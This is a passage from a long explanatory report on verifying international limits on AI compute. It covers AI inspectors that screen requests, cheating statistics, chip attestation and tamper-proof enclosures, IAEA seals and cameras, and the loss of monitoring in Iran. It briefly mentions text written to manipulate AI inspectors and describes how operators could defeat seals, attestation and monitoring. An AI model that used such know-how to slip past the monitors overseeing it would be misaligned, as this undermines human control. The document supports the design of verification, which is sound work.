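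Screening for forbidden uses is harder still, because it requires judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors, but they will sometimes make mistakes, and text written to manipulate them might get past them. Suppose the verifier checks 3,000 requests a day and the inspectors wrongly flag one in 1,000. An honest operator would face about three false alarms a day. An operator that broke the rules in 0.1 percent of requests would cause about six alarms a day, assuming that the inspectors recognised every violation. But an honest operator would also have six or more alarms on about one day in twelve, so one such day would be weak evidence of a violation.

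Over 30 days, the honest operator would trigger about 90 alarms and the cheater about 180, which is a clear difference. A more careful cheater could break the rules in only 0.01 percent of requests, which in Cankaya's example fleet would still be 1.7 million forbidden requests a day. That would add about nine alarms to the 90, which is within normal variation. Checking 100 times as many requests would expose this cheater, but it would also produce 300 false alarms a day to investigate.

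The comparison also requires knowing how many alarms a hall produces when its operator is honest. Cankaya wants the system tested before use to identify the typical false alarms and their causes. The tests would have to run on equipment the operator does not control, because an operator that cheated during them would make its cheating look normal.

After an alarm, the verifier could first challenge more records from the same chips and hour. A random hardware error would probably leave most of them unaffected, whereas a substituted model would affect many. This check would not catch an operator that scattered single forbidden answers among ordinary ones. Investigating further would require the disclosure procedure, which nobody has written yet. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. He also asks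 what AI verification could learn from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections.

### A data centre built as a test

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed building a "fully verifiable data center" as a pilot. A new consortium would coordinate the project, led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The pilot would test whether parts that work separately can form a data centre that runs frontier AI at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would help look for ways to evade the checks. IFP expects a complete prototype to take a series of pilots. It does not commit to Cankaya's design, and also considers power meters, controls on the chip and AI inspectors.

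IFP would start with smaller test clusters, since a single rack of advanced servers can cost over $3 million. It also suggests a competition in which each team gets a cluster of less than a megawatt and the teams sign mock agreements with one another. Teams could win prizes by cheating without being caught or by proving that another team had cheated. If some teams stayed honest and the others did not know which, the competition could show how often ordinary faults look like cheating. False accusations would need a penalty, or teams would have an incentive to report every anomaly as a violation.

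A competition might also bring in outside criticism. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports an emerging consensus on what to build after a workshop of about 40 people. But IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on technical AI verification, even by optimistic measures, so the consensus comes from a very small field. Lucid Computing hopes to have a complete system in a production-grade data centre within 18 months, and to pay a team to break it.

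## The case for placing the controls closer to the chip

Guards, cameras and network taps stay in a hall only as long as the host government allows them. If the government withdraws permission, as Iran did for much of the IAEA's monitoring, the chips keep working but the verifier can no longer track them. A third group of researchers proposes putting the controls on the AI chip, or in a sealed case around it, so that the controls move with the chip.

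*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor, which would have access to all the data and instructions passing in and out. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work. It is a design study, although there is a prototype that takes detailed power measurements.

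### What a chip can do that a wall can't

A control on the chip can make permission to use it expire. For example, the guarantee processor could require an approved update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. A government that expelled the inspectors on 1 March would be unable to use its chips by about 1 June, unless its engineers defeated the lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such locks into the next generation of AI chips. Each chip would contain many copies of a circuit that checks for a signed licence, so disabling a few would not defeat the lock.

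An expiring licence would also work on stolen chips, which guards at a declared hall cannot reach. A three-month licence would be too long, because by MIRI's figures 1,000 H100s in a warehouse could finish a banned training run in 12 days. The licence would have to expire within days, or the chip would have to block the training itself. Petrie and colleagues would make the interval adjustable, but if it were short, a fault in the licensing service could quickly stop honest operators' chips too.

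Relying less on visits might make an agreement easier to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspections created opportunities for espionage as well as assurance. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, hardware checks would not depend on an auditor's capacity to oversee a growing number of AI systems. They would also suit rivals who cannot agree on an auditor.

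Security at the level of the building depends on trusting everything inside it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats a whole data centre as the extreme case of a secure enclosure. Larger enclosures are quicker to deploy, but they have more places for flaws, and an attacker who gets through one can reach every chip inside. If each chip has its own enclosure, the attacker has to break into each one separately.

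The chip is also the best place to observe the computation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chip could certify that a particular model produced a particular answer, or that a training run used particular code and data. Guarantee processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into one statement, for example that training a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing the actual number.

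None of this would show how someone uses the result. If a user asks a model to find weaknesses in a computer system, the chip does the same work whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

### How a chip proves what it is running

The basic technique is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and software so that someone elsewhere can check it. The manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip, which uses it to sign, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to verify that the signature came from that chip.

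Suppose a verifier wants to know what a chip in a distant hall is running. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads. The verifier sends it a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and the random number shows that it isn't a copy of an earlier one. If the hash matches that of the approved software, the verifier has evidence that the chip loaded it.

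Some of this technology is already on sale. In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) notes that devices such as AI chips and network chips can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. In April 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on ways to record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's method, hardware keys sign a list of the software present at the start and a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor can check the developer's full logs against these signatures.

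The signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret, and an operator could still run other software and leave that work out of the logs. Baker and colleagues think secure boot might prevent this omission. A chip with secure boot starts only if its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, so the manufacturer could make that software record everything.

An attacker with the chip on a workbench can replace its software and disturb the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks it, so that the chip wrongly accepts the replacement. Designers can make this harder, for example by repeating the check, but Petrie and Aarne conclude that attestation on existing chips is probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that if someone breaks the cryptographic method built into a chip, the owner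 has to replace the hardware.

### What the enclosure adds

The enclosure is meant to keep attackers away from the chip and its key. A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of tampering, as a seal does, while a tamper-responsive one reacts automatically. For example, sensors can measure the resistance of a fine electrical mesh in the enclosure's walls. Drilling a hole changes the resistance, and the device erases its keys before the attacker can reach them. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power.

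Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking past work. It can't enforce a promise about future work, because a government that no longer cares about getting caught could open the enclosure and remove the guarantee processor. The device would then have to destroy the AI chip, perhaps with a surge of voltage.

Heat makes such an enclosure hard to build. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry the heat out, and any opening for the coolant is a possible way in.

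The size of the enclosure affects how much data must be encrypted and how often the enclosure must be opened. Data that leaves it needs encryption, or an attacker could read or alter it on the cable. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3 percent of its computing power. If the enclosure held the whole server, only the traffic to the wider network would need encryption, which would take about 0.5 percent. But with more chips inside, one of them is more likely to fail, and repairing it means opening an enclosure that is meant to stay sealed.

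### Why rivals may not trust the same silicon

A verifier can trust a signed statement only if it trusts the chip that signed it. Arms-control researchers faced the same problem with equipment that measures a nuclear warhead and displays only "yes" or "no". The warhead's owner worries that the device leaks the measurements, which can reveal the design, while the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to display "yes".

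Three decades of work have not solved this problem except in the simplest chips, and a review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. This summary isn't neutral, since Cankaya wants the field to put much less effort into jointly trusted AI chips. But the comparison probably makes AI chips look easier to trust than they are, because they are far more complicated than a device that only has to answer yes or no.

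*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to detect sabotage at stages from a chip's design to its manufacture, and finds that no single technique is sufficient. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips. A saboteur could hide a flaw in a circuit design that the chipmaker bought from another company, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the finished package. Cankaya and colleagues point out that nobody can patch such flaws once the chips are in use.

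FlexHEG's designers reply that the two sides would have to trust only the enclosure and the guarantee processor, which is simpler than the whole AI chip and whose design could be public. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rivals design these parts together and justify every choice to each other. If that failed, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock whenever their outputs differed. One bloc's enclosure would sit inside the other's. This might raise the overhead from 5 percent to 10 percent, which Aarne and Petrie think would be tolerable.

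Cankaya's design also pairs devices from each side, but only at the taps and in the isolated room, where both sides can guard and replace them. FlexHEG needs a pair in every enclosure, which could mean hundreds of thousands of pairs. With FlexHEG, each bloc could also stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

That power might be the hardest part to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which a few of the operator's own chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one. This removes the threat of a foreign off switch, but a government that expelled the inspectors could keep its chips running.

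### Time to practise and time to build

Anyone who can buy a chip can study it in a laboratory and practise attacks until one works. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware trust. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion if the chips' security features were flawed.

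Enclosures have a better public record. In April 2025, only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, had the top US government rating for resisting physical attack, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available, but they can't estimate what each additional device would cost an attacker. If it were $10,000, a state could unlock the 390 H100s it needs for a banned training run within a month for $3.9 million, which is very little for a government. At $1 million each, it would cost $390 million, and every attempt would carry some risk of discovery.

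New hardware also takes years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the controls to all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

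Adding devices to existing servers would be quicker. One option is to replace the network card, which handles traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster, with a version that also acts as the guarantee processor. Experts disagree widely about whether any of this could work between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

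### Attested chips in a watched hall

Few researchers would rely on the chip alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. All four that include on-chip verification also include inspectors, cameras and monitoring devices outside the chip. Two of those four came from MIRI, so they show less consensus than four independent proposals would.

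Aarne would extend attestation to a whole data centre and combine it with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and a verifiable record of who enters. The cameras and entry records might detect someone carrying chips to a laboratory to extract their keys, which attestation can't detect. Attestation might in turn detect an operator loading a forbidden model over the network, which cameras can't.

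Petrie and colleagues expect that the physical security of early FlexHEGs might rely heavily on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. Cankaya would accept a chip's signing keys as an extra layer. The practical disagreement is therefore about how far evidence from the chip itself can be trusted, and how soon.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, outside measurements, on-chip controls and re-execution to be technically sufficient inside monitored halls. Their confidence depends partly on being able to cut power to the whole building as a last resort. They also set aside sovereignty, although the cameras and entry records need the host's permission. If the host withdraws permission, only the locks on the chips remain, and the host's engineers can try to defeat them undisturbed.

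A more ordinary obstacle is the lack of standards. Aarne says much of the technology exists, but governments can't mandate it or negotiate about it without a precise description. In *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, Rekhi, Goren and Guo report that a January 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, was still calling for common vocabularies and ways to assess trust in hardware.

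### Where the three views part

How much the chip has to do depends on how well the building can be watched and sealed. Researchers who would count chips, check data links or control the hardware disagree on seven questions:

1. Do seals and cameras hold against a state that controls the site and can rehearse its attacks?
2. Can inspectors confirm that the operator built the hall as declared, with no hidden cables or machines?
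3. Can guards at the gate catch something as small as a chip or a storage drive?
4. Can the seal survive the daily repairs that a hall full of servers needs?
5. Can the verifier limit the information that crosses the boundary, including through power, heat and sound?
6. What could an operator compute inside a hall that stays sealed, and would it matter if the results never left?
7. Can inspectors do all this on a gigawatt campus with the staff and money that governments would provide?

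## Do seals and cameras hold against a state?

This question has the longest practical record of the seven. IAEA inspectors have sealed nuclear material since the 1960s, and in 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. All this experience concerns uranium, plutonium and the machines that handle them, so it applies to an AI hall only by analogy. Laboratory tests of seals add some direct measurements, but none from a data centre.

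Seals and cameras let a small staff monitor many sites. The IAEA had a core group of about 275 inspectors in 2022, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2023, the average verification took between four and five days of inspectors' time. For the rest of the year, inspectors relied on the seals and cameras they had left in place.

### A metal seal, a fibre loop and a camera

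The traditional metal seal is a copper and brass capsule about the size of a coin. An inspector passes a wire around the item, such as a container lid, brings the ends together inside the capsule and snaps it shut. The inner surfaces carry unique markings. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), the inspector examines the wire and the container on a later visit, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna for staff to check the markings, so the result comes only after the inspector has left the site.

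A newer seal of aluminium and polycarbonate removes that delay and needs no battery. The inspector takes three reference photographs with a special camera when attaching the seal, then uses the same camera on the next visit to compare the patterns on the spot. The IAEA planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and was still gradually replacing the old seal in mid-2025.

Metal and plastic seals are passive, which means they can show that someone opened the item but not when. An electronic seal sends light around a loop of optical fibre. If someone opens the loop, the light stops arriving and the seal records the date and time. An inspector later attaches a reader, checks the digital signature on the record and compares each opening with what the operator declared, so the operator can open the item for legitimate work without waiting for an inspector. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness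 and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an annual report to its member states, says the latest model had reached eight facilities in four countries.

A surveillance camera needs a seal too. Technicians mount the camera in view of the item, seal its housing and set it to take pictures at fixed intervals. The camera signs the images digitally, and a battery keeps it running through a power cut. Inspectors examine the housing, check the signatures, look for gaps in the sequence and then review the pictures. Some cameras send their data to the IAEA. Software does part of the review, and by mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada.

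Inspectors trust these devices because the IAEA controls them, but the devices stay on the host's territory for months at a time. A state could study a camera's position and routine, or try to extract the key the camera uses to sign its images. Cankaya therefore wants guards or other sensors to watch the monitoring equipment itself.

### Why inspectors put two devices on one item

A broken camera can leave the same gap in the record as a sabotaged one. Where the material would be difficult to measure again, inspectors often use dual containment and surveillance, which means two devices that work independently and do not share a weakness. A cask of spent fuel might have a metal seal on its lid and a camera pointed at it. A power fault could stop the camera but would not affect the seal.

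If the camera fails and the seal is intact, inspectors can usually rely on the seal while they investigate the fault. If both fail, or one shows that someone opened the cask, they have to establish again what is inside, which may mean measuring the fuel or counting items. In 2025, the IAEA reported that it had approved a dual system at a dry storage facility in Brazil.

Adding a second device greatly improves reliability when the two fail independently. The IAEA says its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments exceeded 99.9 percent availability in the year to June 2025, by which it means fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses. Suppose a hall had 200 such devices, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing between two inspections. The chance of at least one failure would be about 18 percent. If the devices were arranged in 100 pairs, the chance that both devices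 failed in at least one pair would be about 0.01 percent.

A fire or a flood could disable both devices at once, so the real figure would be higher. More importantly, availability measures only breakdowns. A camera that works perfectly while showing a false picture counts as available, as does a seal that someone has opened and reclosed without leaving a trace. The high figure is good evidence that the equipment can run for years in difficult places, but very little evidence that it can resist a state.

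### What laboratory tests have found

The best-known tests of that resistance come from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia examined 94 types of passive and electronic seal, including commercial and US government designs, and found a quick, cheap way to defeat every one. Johnston's team later extended the sample to 244 types. A practised person working alone could typically defeat a seal in less than a minute with a few dollars' worth of tools. Devising the attack usually took minutes or hours.

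After these results, no one should expect a seal alone to stop a government. They are weaker evidence of how often a trained inspector would notice an attack on a modern safeguards seal. Many of the 244 types were inexpensive commercial products, and Johnston's team argued that small changes to the seals and better training for inspectors would stop many of the attacks. The tests also came before the IAEA's current passive and electronic seals. The IAEA Bulletin says that prototypes of the new passive seal were tested in field conditions and extreme situations, but it gives no success rate for attackers.

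The attackers in the laboratory also had to defeat only the seal. In a monitored hall, a camera would record anyone who spent a minute at a sealed cabinet, and that person would have to explain the visit. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of noticing an attack on the seal and an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the visit on camera, they would detect 55 percent of attempts. A state that had rehearsed on a replica might lower both chances.

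Field experience can't supply the missing rate. Nobody knows how many of the 26,000 seals that inspectors verified in 2023 had been attacked, though probably very few were. If a state had defeated one without leaving a trace, inspectors would have counted it as verified too. A long record without exposed attacks could therefore mean that the seals are very good, that there were very few attempts, or that a few attempts worked.

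### How the record in Iran broke

The best-documented recent failure of continuity of knowledge began on 23 February 2021, when Iran made the political decision to stop carrying out the voluntary measures in the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the deal, the IAEA had more monitoring equipment in Iran than the country's basic safeguards agreement required. Iran let this extra equipment keep running, but the recordings stayed in Iran under IAEA seal, and inspectors would receive them only if Iran returned to the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that Iran let the agency service the equipment every three months.

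In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data. The workshop made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in between.

The IAEA's April report under the same title (2022) says that Iran then moved the machines from Karaj to a site at Natanz, where inspectors found on 4 April that all of them were still under seal and so had not been operating. On 12 April, the inspectors finished installing cameras there and then removed the seals, and Iran said the machines would start work the next day. Seals had been enough while the machines were idle, but the inspectors needed a record of what the machines produced once they were running.

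That arrangement lasted less than two months. On 8 June 2022, Iran announced that it would remove the monitoring equipment that went beyond its basic agreement, including 27 cameras. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that around 40 cameras under the basic agreement would stay. The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment returned within three or four weeks and the old recordings remained under seal. After that, it would need much stricter measures. In June 2026, the agency still did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had been unable to verify work at the relevant workshops since February 2021.

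War then interrupted the checks on the uranium itself. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections on the first day and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent (weapons-grade is about 90 percent), of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms.

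For material of this kind, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of enough for a bomb within one month. The agency had been without access for five months when its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the damaged sites. In June the agency had known almost exactly how much uranium there was, but by November it could not confirm that the uranium was still there.

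Iran did allow some visits. By 27 February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged declared facility at least once since the attacks, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had not entered any of the damaged ones, according to the IAEA's next report in that series (2026). Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the attacks had made normal safeguards untenable.

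The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June but had no access to other declared facilities in the preceding months. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks about resuming inspections could not proceed under the threat of further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

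The agency also knows of one enrichment plant it has never seen. Iran declared the plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran on 19 November 2026 to let the inspectors back in and accused it of "stonewalling".

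### A defeated seal and a forbidden visit

The IAEA attributes the gaps in its monitoring of Iran to damaged equipment, removed cameras, attacks and refused access. It does not blame secretly opened seals in these reports, so better seals would have changed almost nothing.

If a state defeats a seal, the next inspection finds no violation, and the forbidden work continues while the verifier believes the state is complying. The chance of detection in the deterrence inequality is then lower than the verifier thinks. Stronger seals, a second device or unannounced visits can raise it.

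A state that refuses a visit immediately shows that it is obstructing inspection, but the verifier can then no longer find out what else the state is doing. The refusal may not be a sign of cheating. Iran objected to inspections after other states had bombed its facilities. It also complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the IAEA's information had to stay confidential. A government with inspectors in its AI halls might also fear that their information would be used against it, especially if they came from a rival that could choose targets from their reports.

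According to the IAEA, cameras, seals and unattended instruments were vital to preserving continuity of knowledge at sites its inspectors had difficulty reaching, particularly in Ukraine. The equipment could stand in for visits there because the host still wanted the monitoring to work, but in Iran it could not replace the host's consent.

The place where recordings are stored also matters. Iran kept them on its own territory, so the agency could seal them against tampering but could not view them. An AI operator would probably want a similar arrangement, since video of a hall could reveal its layout and working methods. If the operator sent out hashes of the video, as Cankaya proposes for network traffic, the verifier could detect later changes, but the operator could still withhold the originals. If the host closed the site, the verifier would have the hashes but no video to check against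 them.

An agreement could reduce the damage by specifying what the operator must shut down if monitoring stops. For example, it might require the operator to switch the hall off within hours of a camera failure that the operator could not repair. Satellites or power data might show whether the operator had done so. A legal duty to admit inspectors is weaker protection. The IAEA told Iran that its obligations could not be suspended under any circumstances, but 17 months after the first attacks, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

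### From a storage cask to a hall door

A cask of spent fuel may sit in one place for years, and an intact seal shows that nobody has opened it. But technicians enter a working data hall every day, often for repairs, so a passive seal on the main door would break on the first morning and provide no useful evidence after that. The camera and entry log matter much more on that door.

Seals still have a use on the parts of the hall that should stay closed:

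| Part of the hall | How often it should open | Suitable monitoring | Closest nuclear practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency exits and unused floor panels | Almost never | Passive seals | Seals on hatches |
| Housings of cameras and network taps | Only for servicing | Passive and electronic seals, with a camera on the housing | Seals on IAEA equipment |
| Racks that an agreement requires to be off | Only when inspectors agree | Seals, or a laser curtain around the row | Stored casks and Iran's idle machines |
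| Racks in use | Whenever a part needs attention | Cameras and a repair log | Iran's machines after they restarted |
| Main door | Many times a day | Cameras and an electronic log | Facilities where material moves regularly |

A laser curtain detects anything that enters a marked area, so inspectors can protect a group of casks without sealing each one. The IAEA had installed such systems at five facilities in four countries by the end of 2024. This method would suit a row of switched-off racks well, but every technician working around running racks would set it off.

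A working data hall is more like a factory that processes nuclear material than a store that holds it. Japan is building a plant that will make fuel containing plutonium, and the IAEA's draft plan for it relies heavily on unattended instruments that transmit data remotely. The main building is not due to be finished until March 2028, so the plan has yet to be tested in operation. The plant's instruments will also be able to measure plutonium directly, whereas cameras in a data hall cannot measure computation.

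Suppose a hall's main door opens 40 times a day, or 3,600 times in the 90 days between inspections. An electronic seal or door sensor would record the time of each opening. If 1 percent of the openings did not match the operator's log, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding a mismatch. But if an operator needed only one illicit opening to bring in a drive, a sample of 300 would have only about an 8 percent chance of including it. Software therefore has to compare every opening with the log and the video, and people can examine the ones it flags. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the legitimate openings, they would have about 36 false alarms to review.

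Even a perfect comparison of the footage with the log would miss a forbidden object inside a logged delivery that looked normal. The camera can show that a technician took one server to rack 14 at the declared time, but not what was inside the server. Inspectors would still need design information verification to look for cables hidden before the cameras were installed.

Gaps in monitoring also matter sooner for compute than for enrichment. The IAEA could contemplate a gap of three or four weeks in Iran because enriching uranium and making centrifuges are slow. By MIRI's figures, a hall of 8,192 H100s could complete a training run at the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit in about 34 hours, or 15 to 20 such runs in three to four weeks. If the rule concerns training and cameras or taps are the main evidence of what the chips are doing, a gap of two days may be too long.

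The chip count is easier to recover, because inspectors can return, recount and reseal the exits. But a recount would not reveal a finished training run, because the chips would all still be there and the operator could have copied the model elsewhere. A verifier that only wants to keep chips in place can therefore tolerate much longer gaps in monitoring than one that wants to know how the operator used them.

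### Tests that would settle the question

The missing figure is how often inspectors catch a well-funded team that has had time to practise. A useful test would give the attackers several months, a replica of the room and many copies of the actual seals and cameras, and would count only attacks made after this preparation. Inspectors would then examine the devices without knowing which ones the team had attacked, because people who expect an attack on every seal look more closely than they would on an ordinary visit.

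Such a test need not be enormous. In the earlier deterrence example, a detection rate above 10 percent was enough to deter an attack. If inspectors caught at least four of ten independent attacks, the testers could reject a rate of 10 percent or lower with more than 95 percent confidence. Showing that inspectors catch at least 95 percent of attacks would be much harder, because they would have to catch 59 out of 59. The test would also need about 300 untouched devices. If inspectors reported tampering on none of them, the false-alarm rate would probably be below 1 percent.

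A second trial should run in a working hall for at least three months, with ordinary repairs and a normal staff, because testing individual seals would leave out the daily traffic. The attackers would sometimes try to remove a marked chip, bring in a drive or reach a protected cable. The verifier would have to find these attempts among thousands of legitimate entries, using only the cameras, seals and logs that an agreement would allow. The results should include the number of unexplained openings and the time spent reviewing them, since a system that catches every attack but flags half the repairs would be unusable.

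In the same trial, organisers could disable some cameras without warning for an hour, a day and a week, and let the attackers exploit each gap. Inspectors would then try to restore the chip count and work out what the hall had computed. The results would show how long a gap can last before inspectors can no longer check each rule, and when the operator should have to switch off.

No red team can test whether a government will keep letting inspectors in during a crisis, but negotiators could at least rehearse the procedure with officials from both sides. In one exercise, the host might report a fire and ask the inspectors to leave for two days. In another, it might cite a credible threat of attack and refuse to say when they could return. Both sides would have to decide which machines had to stop, and what evidence would allow them to restart, before anyone knew whether the host was cheating.

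## Can inspectors confirm that the hall was built as declared?

Seals and cameras can only show whether a hall has changed since an earlier inspection. If inspectors missed a cable or a room at the start, intact seals won't reveal it. Nuclear inspectors try to prevent this with design information verification, in which the operator describes the facility and inspectors check that the building matches the description and that nobody has changed it since. The evidence on whether this would work for an AI hall consists of analogies to nuclear plants and an embassy in Moscow, along with some calculations about electricity and heat.

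### What the operator declares, and when

The operator of a nuclear plant fills in a questionnaire about the plant's purpose, capacity, layout and equipment, and the government passes the answers to the IAEA. *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) lists what inspectors then check. They confirm the plant's location and outside dimensions, the size and number of the main vessels and pipes, and the route that nuclear material takes through the plant. They also look for any space that the operator left off the drawings, including basements, sub-basements and pipe trenches.

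Inspectors do most of this checking with simple tools. They walk through the building with the drawings, a tape measure, a laser distance meter and photographs or sketches from the last visit. They typically repeat the check once a year and may come back when the operator modifies the plant or shuts it down.

Inspectors can confirm a hall's design much more easily if they see the drawings before it is built. Under the original nuclear safeguards rule, states did not have to send in the questionnaire until six months before a plant started operating (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*). By then the plant was already standing, and inspectors had to fit their equipment around it. At Tokai, a Japanese plant that began separating plutonium from spent fuel in 1978, early attempts to do this were either unusable or inadequate.

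In 1992, the IAEA changed its rule so that states would declare a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the change in 2003, but announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old version. The agency replied that a state could not drop the rule on its own. In September 2009, Iran declared an enrichment plant that it was already building inside a mountain at Fordow. The declaration was late under the new rule but early under the old one, which set the deadline at six months before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran followed the new rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021. Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which is part of the same dispute.

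An AI agreement would have to say when a party must declare a new hall, and whether it can later withdraw from that duty. The safest rule is to require the declaration as soon as the party decides to build. A large hall could finish a banned training run within two days of being switched on, so inspectors who first heard of it on opening day might arrive too late.

### Nearly twenty years at Rokkasho

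The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan has a planned throughput of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, eight times that of Tokai. The IAEA began preparing for it in 1987 and set up a project office in 1991. Construction started in 1993, and the builders first expected to finish by 1997, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator confirms safety of Japanese reprocessing plant*. The IAEA's project was still running in 2006. Its final-stage team had about 35 people, including laboratory staff, software specialists and experts on loan from five countries.

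Six years' notice before construction helped less than it should have. Ehinger and Johnson report that the IAEA could not yet say what it needed, and that the operator's contracts made design changes very difficult. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger 2010), a companion paper, adds that the agency started work on its data system for inspectors much too late. The operator then had to change how it formatted and sent its declarations.

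Checking everything proved impossible, so the inspectors ranked the plant's features by importance. They checked some completely and others only in a small random sample. Of the plant's hundreds of vessels, the inspectors decided that slightly fewer than 100 mattered for safeguards. Each of these had to be calibrated to establish how much liquid it held at a given reading. For the least important vessels, the inspectors relied on the operator's measurements. They watched at least one calibration run for the more important ones, and three for the most important. Ehinger and Johnson describe this work as "cumbersome, slow, and resource intensive".

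One of the most important vessels, the tank that first measures the dissolved fuel, still had a serious flaw. Japan had built and tested an exact copy before installing the real tank. During commissioning, however, air was found to be collecting under sheaths inside the tank and distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. Nobody was hiding anything, but correct drawings and a test on a replica had not shown how the installed equipment would behave.

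Much of the plant's pipework runs through cells, concrete rooms that become too radioactive to enter once the plant is operating. The inspectors traced the critical pipes and rechecked a random selection of cells just before the builders closed them permanently. They tried to maintain continuity of knowledge between the first check and the closure, but did not always succeed.

From 2002 to 2006, the inspectors at the plant also used a laser scanner that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had developed for them. Jung, Lebrun and colleagues explain the method in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*. The scanner sweeps a laser around the room and measures the distance to every surface it hits. Inspectors repeat this from several positions, because a pipe hides whatever is behind it, and software combines the scans into a three-dimensional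 model accurate to about a millimetre. They compare the model with the operator's drawings. On a later visit they scan the room again, and the software highlights anything that has moved by more than a distance they choose.

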